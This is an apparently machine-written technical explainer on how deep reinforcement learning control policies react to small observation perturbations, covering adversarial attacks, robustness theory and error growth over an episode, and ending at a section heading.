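# Sensitivity of deep reinforcement learning policies to small input changes, and how it is measured

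## Policies, observations and small input changes

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a video game character. The network acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. The trained network is a policy, a function that turns an observation (such as sensor readings or pixels) into an action. A very small change in the observation can sometimes produce a very different action. This matters when a policy controls a machine, because sensors are never exact and attackers can tamper with some of them.

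*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, in which a simulated robot crosses a grid towards a target. Four proximity sensors, one per direction, detect whether an obstacle is in the way. Two more inputs give the robot's own position, with a random error of up to half a cell, and another two give the target's position. The robot should never step towards a detected obstacle, whatever its position reading. Yet shifting that reading within its half-cell margin could make trained policies step into an obstacle that the sensors had correctly detected. The researchers had already run 25 of these policies for 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per policy, without a collision. They then used a verifier, software that searches whole regions of inputs instead of sampling them, and found unsafe readings for every policy.

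### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, and the policy, written $\pi$, picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and returns a reward $r$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

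Training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ normally lies between 0 and 1. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) sets it to 0.99 for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. The policies earn +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision, and small rewards for getting closer to the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as a collision now. The action value, or Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Some algorithms train a network to estimate Q and then take the action with the highest estimate.

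The TurtleBot's policy observes nine numbers: seven distances from a lidar, which measures range with laser beams, and the angle and distance to the target. This observation contains only part of the state and doesn't include a map.

A policy's actions can be discrete or continuous. Amir and colleagues allowed three discrete actions: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left, or turn 30° right. Corsi and colleagues used continuous actions in a second experiment with a later TurtleBot, where the policy set a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −1 and 1. A small input change either leaves a discrete action the same or replaces it with another, but it can shift a continuous action by any amount, so it is natural to measure the size of the shift. Stochastic policies output a probability for each action, so an input change shows up first as a shift in those probabilities.

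### How small is small

Researchers usually make "small" precise with a ball around the true input. Given a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the ball holds every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one:

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. The max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change in any single number. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

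The TurtleBot has seven lidar readings, measured in metres. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the max norm allows every beam to be off by up to 1 cm at once. If all seven are off by the full centimetre, the Euclidean size of the change is $0.01 \times \sqrt{7} \approx 0.026$, which is outside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.01. That ball allows an error of 1 cm on one beam if the others are exact, or just under 4 mm on each of the seven. An error of 1 cm can matter. By the calibration of Amir and colleagues, the robot should not drive forward if the front beam reads less than 18.5 cm, and the max-norm ball around a true reading of 18 cm includes 19 cm.

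*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show that such changes could make a trained policy fail, using four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. The brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image are about four times that size, so the altered frames were indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8-bit.

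The max-norm ball has been the default ever since, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes in adopting it. It is more convenient than realistic, because many damaging changes lie outside it. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best recent defences, which use diffusion models, can weaken the effect of attacks confined to such a ball even when $\varepsilon$ is large.

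### Four kinds of change

Robustness researchers study changes to every part of the decision process and call them all "perturbations". At least four cases need to be distinguished, because a result about one is often weak evidence about another.

| Change | What it alters | When | Only what the policy sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Readings, by chance | A fresh draw at each step | Yes |
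| Worst-case change | Readings, in the most damaging way the budget allows | Every step | Yes |
| Single change to the true state | The world itself, such as a moved object | Once, though the consequences may last | No |
| Lasting shift in conditions | The kind of world, such as new obstacles or different friction | The whole episode or deployment | No |

Learned policies can cope surprisingly well with random noise. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), navigation policies kept working among 20 moving obstacles when the lidar noise had a standard deviation of 1 m, more than three times the robot's radius. The performance of two hand-designed planners dropped sharply in the same test. This result is almost no evidence of how the policies would handle worst-case changes, because independent errors on many beams rarely form the harmful combination that a worst-case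 change produces by definition.

Real sensor faults fit neither description neatly. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2019), researchers drove a small car with a neural network controller down real corridors, where reflective surfaces bounced the lidar rays and made some distance readings wrong. About 90% of runs were safe when the reflective surfaces were covered, but the car crashed more often when they were uncovered. Nobody was attacking the car, but the errors were large, persistent and confined to certain rays, so they were unlike independent noise and far outside a 1 cm ball. The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by copying the fault patterns, but could not train a controller that withstood them.

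Changing the true state differs from changing the observation, because the policy may observe the changed state accurately. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied policies for Overcooked, a simulated kitchen game. Before play began, they put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. They measured the size of a change by counting these placements, since a norm on the input would mean little here. Rewards fell significantly even though the observations were accurate throughout. They also found that existing defences, designed for altered observations, may not suit this case.

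A lasting shift in the environment is a larger change still. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on ten start-and-goal routes past different obstacles. The learned policy on its own had no collisions with solid, convex obstacles like those in training, but it collided twice with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out of them and four times with tubes hanging at head height. With a separate safety filter switched on, there were no collisions. The hanging tubes don't fit neatly into one category, because they were new to the environment but also poorly observed. The researchers chose them because thin tubes barely register on a lidar.

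### The state-adversarial setting

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, the standard model for worst-case changes to the observation. At each step, an adversary that can see the true state $s$ picks a false observation $\tilde{s}$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, often the ball defined above. The policy chooses its action based on $\tilde{s}$, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state $s$.

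Their example is a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The coordinates are slightly wrong, so the policy steers correctly for the reported position rather than the actual one, and the car hits a wall. The adversary can be a person, or it can represent the worst measurement error within the sensor's tolerance.

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

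$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

Only the policy uses the false observation $\tilde{s}$. The transition probabilities and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$, so all the lost return comes from poor actions, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out. Two older models do not fit this situation. A partially observable MDP, the usual model of imperfect sensing, fixes the probability of each observation in advance, while here it depends on the adversary's strategy. A robust MDP gives the policy the true state and assumes the worst transition from a set, which suits a lasting shift such as a change of mass or friction.

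Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example of this model in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An adversary that reports the first state as the second, and the other two as the first, makes every action wrong and reduces the return to zero. A policy that picks actions at random doesn't depend on the observation, so the adversary can't affect it, and its return stays above zero. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. That isn't true in this model, and there may be no policy that is best from every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to prove that such a policy may not exist even among those that use the whole history of observations. The paper instead specifies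 in advance how likely each starting state is and solves the problem for that distribution.

### Why control is not image classification

Much of this subject grew out of work on image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog. The analogy with policies is useful but limited, because an observation may have no single correct action, and a changed action can affect later observations.

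Control policies usually have no labelled correct actions to compare against. Huang and colleagues needed a "correct" action to attack, so they used the one the policy itself rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is mostly right. Often several actions are acceptable, and whether one was a mistake may depend on what happens next. Amir and colleagues found TurtleBot policies that alternate between right and left turns forever, though neither turn is wrong on its own. The verifier found sensor readings that would start such a loop for 619 of the 780 policies they examined.

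Each action a policy takes affects its next observation, so one bad action can carry the robot somewhere its training never covered. This feedback can also help, since a robot that takes a wrong turn may see the obstacle better and correct itself. In one of the simulated loops, an extra obstacle 30° to the robot's left changed the observation just enough to break the loop, and the robot reached its target.

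### Sensitivity and robustness

Sensitivity is how much a policy's output changes when its input changes slightly, and it depends only on the policy. Robustness, which also depends on the environment, is how well reward or safety holds up under a stated set of input changes. Low sensitivity limits the damage an adversary can do (Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the lost return), but a policy can easily have low sensitivity or robustness without the other.

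Suppose a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, and a one-millimetre change in one beam's reading changes which side it chooses. The policy is extremely sensitive at that point, but this does no harm as long as the robot doesn't keep switching sides. Now suppose a policy drives forward whenever its readings put an obstacle within 18.5 cm. It has no sensitivity in that region, and it crashes every time. The random policy in the three-state example is also completely insensitive, and it performs worse than the optimal policy whenever the observations are accurate.

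Finding unsafe inputs does not by itself show that a policy is sensitive to small input changes. Of the 780 TurtleBot policies, all with success rates of at least 96% in training, 752 had some reading at which they would drive into an obstacle in front of them. This count does not show whether the action flips between neighbouring readings or stays wrong across a wide region. A policy can also complete a test run without a collision and still not be robust. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies that both reached the goal without a collision. It calculated the range of movements each policy could make under bounded sensor error, and one policy's range overlapped the obstacles.

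Sometimes the task itself requires a sharp change of action. *IPAPRec* (2021) describes two nearly identical lidar scans of a gap between obstacles. In one the robot fits through, and in the other it has to go round, so a policy that chose the same action for both would be wrong in one of them. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets such cases aside by defining a state's intrinsic neighbourhood as the allowed false observations whose best action is the same as the true state's. If the adversary has to stay inside this neighbourhood, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one, and robustness does not reduce performance in normal conditions. The paper argues that the states where this fails make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. That may well be right by volume, but it is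 less reassuring for a robot that works among doorways and furniture, because the exceptions sit close to the obstacles, where a wrong action is most likely to end in a collision.

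## Why a small input change can switch an action

A policy with discrete actions usually computes a score for each action and takes the one with the highest score. An input change switches the action if it gives a different action the highest score. When the policy has many inputs, small changes to each of them can be enough, because their effects on the scores can add up.

### Many tiny changes add up

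Suppose a policy either brakes or drives on, whichever scores higher, and each score is a weighted sum of the same 100 inputs. The braking score minus the driving score is then also a weighted sum of those inputs. Suppose each weight in this difference is +0.1 or −0.1, and the difference is currently 0.5, so the policy brakes. If every input shifts by 0.06, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, each shift lowers the difference by only 0.006, but all 100 together lower it by 0.6. The difference is now −0.1, so the policy drives on.

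If the signs of the shifts are random, most of them cancel out. The typical change in the gap is $0.006 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.06$, a tenth of the worst case, and a flip would take a draw more than eight standard deviations from the average. For weights $w_i$ and a max-norm budget $\varepsilon$, the two effects on the gap are

$$\text{worst case} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \text{typical random case} = \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

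With $n$ weights of equal size, the worst-case input change has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a random one. That ratio is 10 here, and it would be 84 for the 84 × 84 pixel images that Atari policies often receive.

Over a small enough step, a deep network behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the gradient of the score gap between actions in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used in their Atari attacks, relies on this approximation. It moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The success of these attacks is good evidence that the linear approximation is accurate enough to find damaging changes, though it doesn't rule out other causes of sensitivity.

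*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) proves a more general version for policies that score any number of actions by weighted sums. The proof assumes that in each state considered, the best action's score exceeds every other action's by a margin between two fixed positive limits. It also assumes that the actions' weight vectors have similar lengths and don't overlap too much. A sufficiently long step along the weight vector of some action $b$ then makes the policy choose $b$ in all of these states. A random step of the same length almost never changes the action when there are many inputs, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed one. Korkmaz thinks it plausible that deep policies behave the same way, but the proof doesn't cover them.

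### Near ties between actions

The flip in the example also depended on the policy always taking the top-scoring action. If the policy had instead chosen randomly, using softmax to turn the same scores into probabilities, the probability of braking would have fallen only from about 62% to about 48%.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, studied how close such contests are. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action $a_1$ and the second-best action $a_2$:

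$$g(s) = Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action value under the optimal policy. A network only estimates these values, and if it underestimates the best action and overestimates the second-best, each by more than $g/2$, the policy picks the wrong action. An input change can cause the same error by altering the estimates.

How easily the action flips depends on the gap between the network's scores and on how steeply those scores change with the input. In the example above, multiplying every score by ten would widen the gap to 5, but the scores would also change ten times as steeply, so a shift of just over 0.05 per input would still flip the action. The harm a flip does depends instead on the true gap.

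Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state, and abstaining gives no reward. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by a small amount $g$. Eating once and then always abstaining lowers the expected return by $g$. Eating at every opportunity lowers it by $g/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about $2g$ with a discount factor of 0.99. The loss only doubles because the agent soon leaves the first state. If it never left, losing $g$ at every step would add up to $g/(1-\gamma)$, or $100g$.

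A near tie between the network's scores for two actions is harmless if the actions really are worth almost the same and the policy doesn't keep choosing the worse one, but it is dangerous if one of them leads to a crash.

The true gaps between action values are often small when a policy makes decisions quickly, since each decision then has little effect. Bellemare and colleagues used a simulated bicycle task in which each decision lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes 50,000 or more decisions. They also tried widening the gaps on 60 Atari games with a form of advantage learning, which lowers each action's training target in proportion to how far its value trails the best one. The resulting policies scored significantly higher than ordinary deep Q-networks on 37 games and lower on one. In an episode of Space Invaders, the learned gaps were also much larger. This is good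 evidence that wider gaps help when value estimates are imperfect. It's plausible that the method would also make policies less sensitive to input changes, but the experiments didn't alter the inputs to test this.

### Tasks that need a sharp switch

Some tasks require abrupt switches between actions. Sontag's review of control theory, *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. The dog should pass on the left from some positions and on the right from others, so its choice must change abruptly somewhere in between.

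For topological reasons, no smooth control law can bring the dog to the cat from every allowed position when there is an obstacle in the plane. If one could, a theorem of Milnor's implies that the region of allowed positions could be stretched smoothly into the whole plane. But the obstacle leaves a hole in that region, which stretching can't remove. Some tasks without obstacles have the same problem. A shopping cart can roll and turn but can't slide sideways, so to reach a point directly beside it, it must first turn either clockwise or anticlockwise.

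Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* for policies that must never hit an obstacle. If a ring of vehicles surrounds the obstacle and they all follow the same continuous policy, neighbouring vehicles stay close to each other, so the ring can bend and stretch but can't break. For all of them to reach a goal region on one side, the ring has to sweep across the obstacle, and at least one vehicle hits it. No continuous policy is therefore safe from every starting point in such a task. If the starting points don't surround the obstacle, a safe continuous policy may exist, but it may have to send every vehicle round the same side, even those for which that is a long detour.

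A standard neural network that outputs a steering angle is a continuous function of its input. Zou and colleagues started a simulated vehicle in the middle of a road, 1 cm to the left of the middle and 1 cm to the right, with an obstacle ahead. Near the middle, the continuous policy averaged the left and right manoeuvres and steered almost straight ahead, which broke the safety constraint. A policy that could choose between separate left and right manoeuvres switched abruptly from one to the other and got past the obstacle. The two policies had looked equally safe in the usual tests from random starting points, because the dangerous starts lay within a centimetre or so of the middle. When a real mobile robot started from the centre, it hit a square obstacle under the continuous policy and avoided it under the other.

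*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) found a similar failure in networks that learned from optimal quadcopter paths rather than by reinforcement learning. As the starting height changed, the best path switched from passing above a spherical obstacle to passing below it, and a single network predicted a path that hit the obstacle. A mixture of several networks reproduced the switch, although its paths still grazed the obstacle.

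A less sensitive policy would be more dangerous in these cases. But a sharp switch is also risky if the measurements are noisy. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) showed this with a deep Q-network controlling a simulated vehicle that moved forward at constant speed. The vehicle learned to pass an obstacle on the left if it was left of the centre line and on the right otherwise. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, it passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side of the line. When it started exactly on the line, the noise kept changing which side it appeared to be on, and it drove into the obstacle. The first few wrong turns did almost no harm because the vehicle still had room to go round, but by the end it had no room left.

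De Priester and colleagues note that arbitrarily small noise can cause this, and Sontag makes the same point about discontinuous control laws more generally. Both offer a remedy that uses memory, so the action no longer depends only on the current observation. De Priester and colleagues train separate policies for two overlapping regions, and the vehicle keeps to its chosen side until it is well past the centre line. Sontag suggests holding the chosen direction for a minimum time before measuring again.

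This explanation is the best supported, because it rests on both proofs and experiments with trained policies. However, it applies only close to the boundary between two manoeuvres, and it can't easily explain why a single fixed pattern of pixel changes ruins an entire episode in some Atari games.

### Features that are useful but fragile

Research on image classifiers suggests another cause. Some features of an image help to predict its label but change completely under alterations people can't see. Training for accuracy does not penalize a network for using these "non-robust features". Korkmaz asked whether policies learn such features from their training environments.

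The study looks for high-sensitivity directions. A direction $v$ is a pattern of changes across all the inputs, and the test adds the same small multiple of it to every observation in an episode. The direction is high-sensitivity if this greatly reduces the expected return, while a random pattern of equal size leaves the return about the same. The definition uses return because a changed action isn't necessarily worse.

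Korkmaz trained double deep Q-network policies on six Atari games. An attack algorithm searched for the smallest change to one randomly chosen frame that would switch the policy's action. Korkmaz rescaled this change to a fixed Euclidean size, small enough that random noise of that size had little effect, and added it to every frame of a different episode. In further tests, the change came from a different game or from a policy trained with a different algorithm. The damage measure is 0 at the policy's normal score and 1 at the score it would get by always taking the worst action. The table gives averages over ten episodes for one of the two attack algorithms, an elastic-net method that tends to change fewer pixels.

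| Game | New pattern for each frame | One pattern, same game | One pattern, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A pattern computed from one frame and reused on later frames often did as much damage as patterns computed separately for every frame, and in JamesBond it did far more. The separate patterns pushed the policy towards a different action each time, while the reused pattern kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

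Patterns transferred between games much less consistently when they were made with the other attack, the Carlini–Wagner method. Patterns from another game still caused heavy damage in RoadRunner (0.92) and Pong (0.97), and moderate damage in JamesBond (0.30). In the other three games they did no more damage than random noise. The claim that games share high-sensitivity directions therefore holds only for some pairs of games and some ways of finding the direction.

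The patterns also carried over between training methods. In Pong, a pattern from one network design caused damage of 1.0 in all four variants of the design that Korkmaz tried. Patterns from ordinary policies also harmed adversarially trained policies, with damage of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong.

Korkmaz concludes that the directions come from non-robust features of the environments, not from quirks of individual networks. Part of the argument is that the patterns tended to push many different frames towards the same action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of switches were to a single action, but in TimePilot only 19% were.

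The transfer results are strong evidence that the policies share something, even though the particular inputs that trigger unsafe actions can differ between training runs. They are weaker evidence that the policies share a useful feature of the game. In Korkmaz's linear proof, a step along one action's weights pushes every state towards that action, whether or not those weights correspond to anything useful. Similar networks trained on similar images might also develop similar weaknesses for other reasons. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected features from the environment, retrain the policy and see whether it became less sensitive. Without such a test, the feature explanation is plausible but unproven.

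### What the training loss leaves unchecked

The way training measures error may also make a policy sensitive to small input changes. In Q-learning, the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the difference between the two is the Bellman error. Training reduces the average of this error over the states the policy visits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that a policy can be fragile even when this average is low, and that training should reduce the largest error instead.

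A low average error does not guarantee that a policy will withstand small input changes. Let the states be points on a line of length 1, and let the perturbation budget be 0.01. Suppose the network's values are perfect except for 50 evenly spaced spikes, each just wide enough to contain a few states and high enough to change the preferred action. Narrowing the spikes brings the average error as close to zero as one likes, but the largest error stays high. The policy almost never encounters a spike in normal use, but every state is within 0.01 of one, so an adversary can always make the policy choose wrongly.

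Li and colleagues proved that, in a task they constructed, a value function can be arbitrarily close to the optimal one on average and choose the best action in nearly every state, yet still be fragile. In almost any state, a small change to the observation can make it choose a harmful action. If the value function's largest error is small enough, the only vulnerable states in that task are those near a point where the best action changes. The result shows that ordinary training permits fragile solutions, but leaves open whether training tends to find them.

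Their experiments test the idea on four Atari games, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They couldn't compute the largest error over all states, so they approximated it. For each sample in a training batch, their method searches nearby observations for the one with the largest error, then gives more weight to the samples where that error is worst. The table shows average scores without and with a ten-step gradient attack. The last column shows results for a version that keeps the search but weights all the samples equally.

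| Game | Average error | Squared error | Full method | Search with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 20.6 → 20.7 |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 21.8 → 21.7 | 33.3 → 33.2 | 31.5 → 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 → 27 | 1,315 → 19 | 1,356 → 1,357 | 1,326 → 1,316 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 → 0 | 30,620 → 0 | 49,500 → 48,230 | 40,890 → 36,760 |

Changing the loss clearly changes how fragile the policy is, which supports this explanation. It is less clear which part of the change matters. The last column suggests that most of the benefit comes from searching nearby observations, since the policies keep most of their robustness when the samples have equal weights. But the squared-error policy for Freeway held its score under attack without any search, although that score was already a third lower than the others before the attack.

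In a 2025 follow-up paper, Li and colleagues extended the argument to policies that output action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way to train such policies, also averages over states, in this case a measure of the difference between probability distributions. They argue that robustness again requires controlling the worst case, and developed a version of PPO that approximates this. They report better results than earlier methods on Atari games and simulated robot control tasks, both with and without attacks.

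Both versions of the theory leave out states where an allowed input change alters the best action, including those in the obstacle tasks above. In 2024, Li and colleagues estimated the volume of these exceptions at around $\varepsilon^d$ in a state space with $d$ dimensions, which is tiny when $d$ is large. That estimate fits exceptions clustered around isolated points. But for a vehicle facing an obstacle, the states where going left and going right are equally good form a surface, and the volume within $\varepsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the state has.

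## How one small change grows over an episode

A policy and its environment form a closed loop because each action affects the next observation. A momentary sensor error can therefore affect a robot long after the sensor recovers, by leaving the robot slightly out of place. The policy may correct this deviation within a few steps, or the deviation may keep growing.

### A bound on the growth

Suppose the same policy runs twice from the same starting state, once with exact observations and once with observation errors of at most $\delta$. Let $x_t$ be the distance between the two states at step $t$. Two constants limit how fast this distance can grow. The policy's Lipschitz constant, $M$, is the largest ratio of a change in its action to the change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, $L_f$, is the largest ratio of a change in the next state to the change in the current state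 and action.

The policy's inputs in the two runs differ by at most $x_t + \delta$, so its actions differ by at most $M(x_t + \delta)$. The next states differ by at most $L_f$ times the state and action differences combined:

$$x_{t+1} \le L_f\big(x_t + M(x_t + \delta)\big) = L_f(1+M)\,x_t + L_f M\delta$$

If the error occurs only once, the last term drops out after the first step, and every later step multiplies the bound by $L_f(1+M)$. If this factor is 1.05, the bound grows about 130-fold over 100 steps.

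Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, use a recursion of this kind to bound the return that a walking humanoid robot can lose to observation noise. Over $H$ steps, with a reward whose own Lipschitz constant is $L_r$, they give the bound, up to a constant factor, as

$$H L_r L_f^H \cdot M\delta$$

The $L_f^H$ term makes the bound grow exponentially with the horizon when $L_f$ is above 1. But the published proof drops the $M x_t$ term, which is the policy's reaction to the deviation that has already built up, so the growth factor should be $L_f(1+M)$, not $L_f$. The difference matters most when $L_f$ is exactly 1, because the published derivation then limits the distance between the two runs to linear growth over time, while the full recursion allows exponential growth.

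### When feedback shrinks the error

The bound is loose because it adds up the sizes of the deviations without accounting for their directions. For example, suppose a robot on a line should stay at position 0. Its next position is $s + a$, and the policy steers it back with $a = -0.5s$. Each correction points against the deviation and halves it. But since $L_f = 1$ and $M = 0.5$, the recursion allows the deviation to grow by half at every step. After ten steps, the deviation has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size, while the bound allows 58-fold growth. Even if every position reading is wrong by the same $\delta$, the robot only ends up $\delta$ away from 0.

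A correction can be too strong. With $a = -2.5s$, the robot overshoots to the opposite side at each step, and its deviation grows 1.5-fold each time. A completely insensitive policy, with $a = 0$, never corrects the deviation.

Zeng and colleagues try to get the shrinking behaviour by training an encoder $\phi$, which turns observations into a shorter list of numbers. Suppose the distance between two runs, measured on those numbers, shrinks by a factor $\kappa < 1$ at each step, apart from a new disturbance $\epsilon_t$:

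$$\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s'_{t+1}) \rVert \le \kappa \lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi(s'_t) \rVert + \epsilon_t$$

When $\kappa < 1$, old disturbances fade, and their total effect is at most $1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\kappa)$ times the largest single one. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the total is at most ten times the largest. If the policy's actions differ from those of an optimised policy by at most $\eta$ on average, the theorem bounds the lost return by a constant times $\eta/(1-\kappa)$. The paper describes this bound as independent of the horizon, which is true only if rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the loss per step stays bounded, but the total grows in proportion to the episode's length.

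The theorem assumes contraction, which the training encourages but does not guarantee. One penalty applies when the encodings of two states fail to move closer together, and another keeps the encodings of dissimilar states apart so that the encoder doesn't discard useful information. In simulation, Zeng and colleagues tested a humanoid on uneven ground with twice as much noise in its terrain height map as in training. With their training method, it covered an average distance of 7.0, compared with 5.8 for a policy trained with a smoothness penalty and 0.1 for plain PPO. This is good evidence that the training helps against noise, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation, because the only check on contraction was a visual comparison of a few encoded trajectories.

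A stable system can also become unstable when a learned policy takes over. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied policies that learn only from recordings of an expert. They constructed tasks in which disturbances die out exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. A smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, that look the same in the recordings. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, so a policy that imitates closely will destabilise one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control gave larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it ended up doing better than every learned policy. The proof doesn't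 cover ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy can train on the consequences of its own errors.

### Lyapunov exponents

The growth factor usually varies from step to step, so researchers often measure its long-run average. The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda_1$ is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t \to \infty}\ \lim_{d_0 \to 0}\ \frac{\ln(d_t / d_0)}{t}$$

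The gap between the trajectories after $t$ steps, $d_t$, is roughly $d_0 e^{\lambda_1 t}$ if the initial gap $d_0$ is small. If the exponent $\lambda_1$ is 0.05 per step, a gap of 0.0001 reaches 1 after $\ln(10{,}000)/0.05 \approx 184$ steps. Better sensors that make the initial gap ten times smaller delay this by only about 46 steps.

A state of $N$ numbers has $N$ Lyapunov exponents. The closed loop gradually stretches and squeezes a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis of the ellipsoid, and the sum of the exponents is the growth rate of its volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the signs of the largest exponent and of the sum to distinguish three cases.

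| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Case | What happens to nearby trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | They converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | They separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | They separate exponentially and the volume grows |

The signs of the exponents alone don't prove chaos. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that a system that merely has an unstable balance point can also have a positive exponent. If a ball rests on a saddle, a small displacement might grow at a rate of 0.1 in one direction and shrink at a rate of 0.3 in the other. The largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, but the ball rolls off. Chaos also requires the motion to stay bounded while nearby paths keep separating.

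### Estimating the exponents

Nobody can run a simulation for infinitely many steps or start it with an infinitely small gap. Young and Pugeault approximate both limits with a standard method from the study of dynamical systems:

1. Pick a starting state and make one slightly altered copy for each number in the state, each 0.0001 away in a different direction. The simulated walker has 18 such numbers, so it needs 18 copies.
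2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
3. Measure how far each copy has moved from the original. Left alone, all the offsets would soon line up with the direction of fastest growth, so make them perpendicular again with the Gram–Schmidt procedure.
4. Record the logarithm of each offset's growth, shrink or stretch the offset back to its original length, and continue.
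5. After 1,000 steps, or 100 rounds, divide each offset's total by 1,000 to get one exponent per direction.
6. Repeat from 20 starting states and average the results.

The rescaling in step 4 is needed because two trajectories in a bounded region can't keep moving apart forever. If a gap of 0.0001 levelled off at 1, measuring it only at the end of 1,000 steps would give $\ln(10{,}000)/1000 \approx 0.009$ per step, however fast it grew at first. Young and Pugeault also varied the number of rounds and starting states, and found that the estimates settled by 100 rounds and 20 states.

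The method changes the true state rather than the observation. The results are still relevant to sensor errors, because a wrong reading can lead to a wrong action, which shifts the true state slightly. That deviation then evolves just as it would if the state had been changed directly.

### Chaos in trained policies

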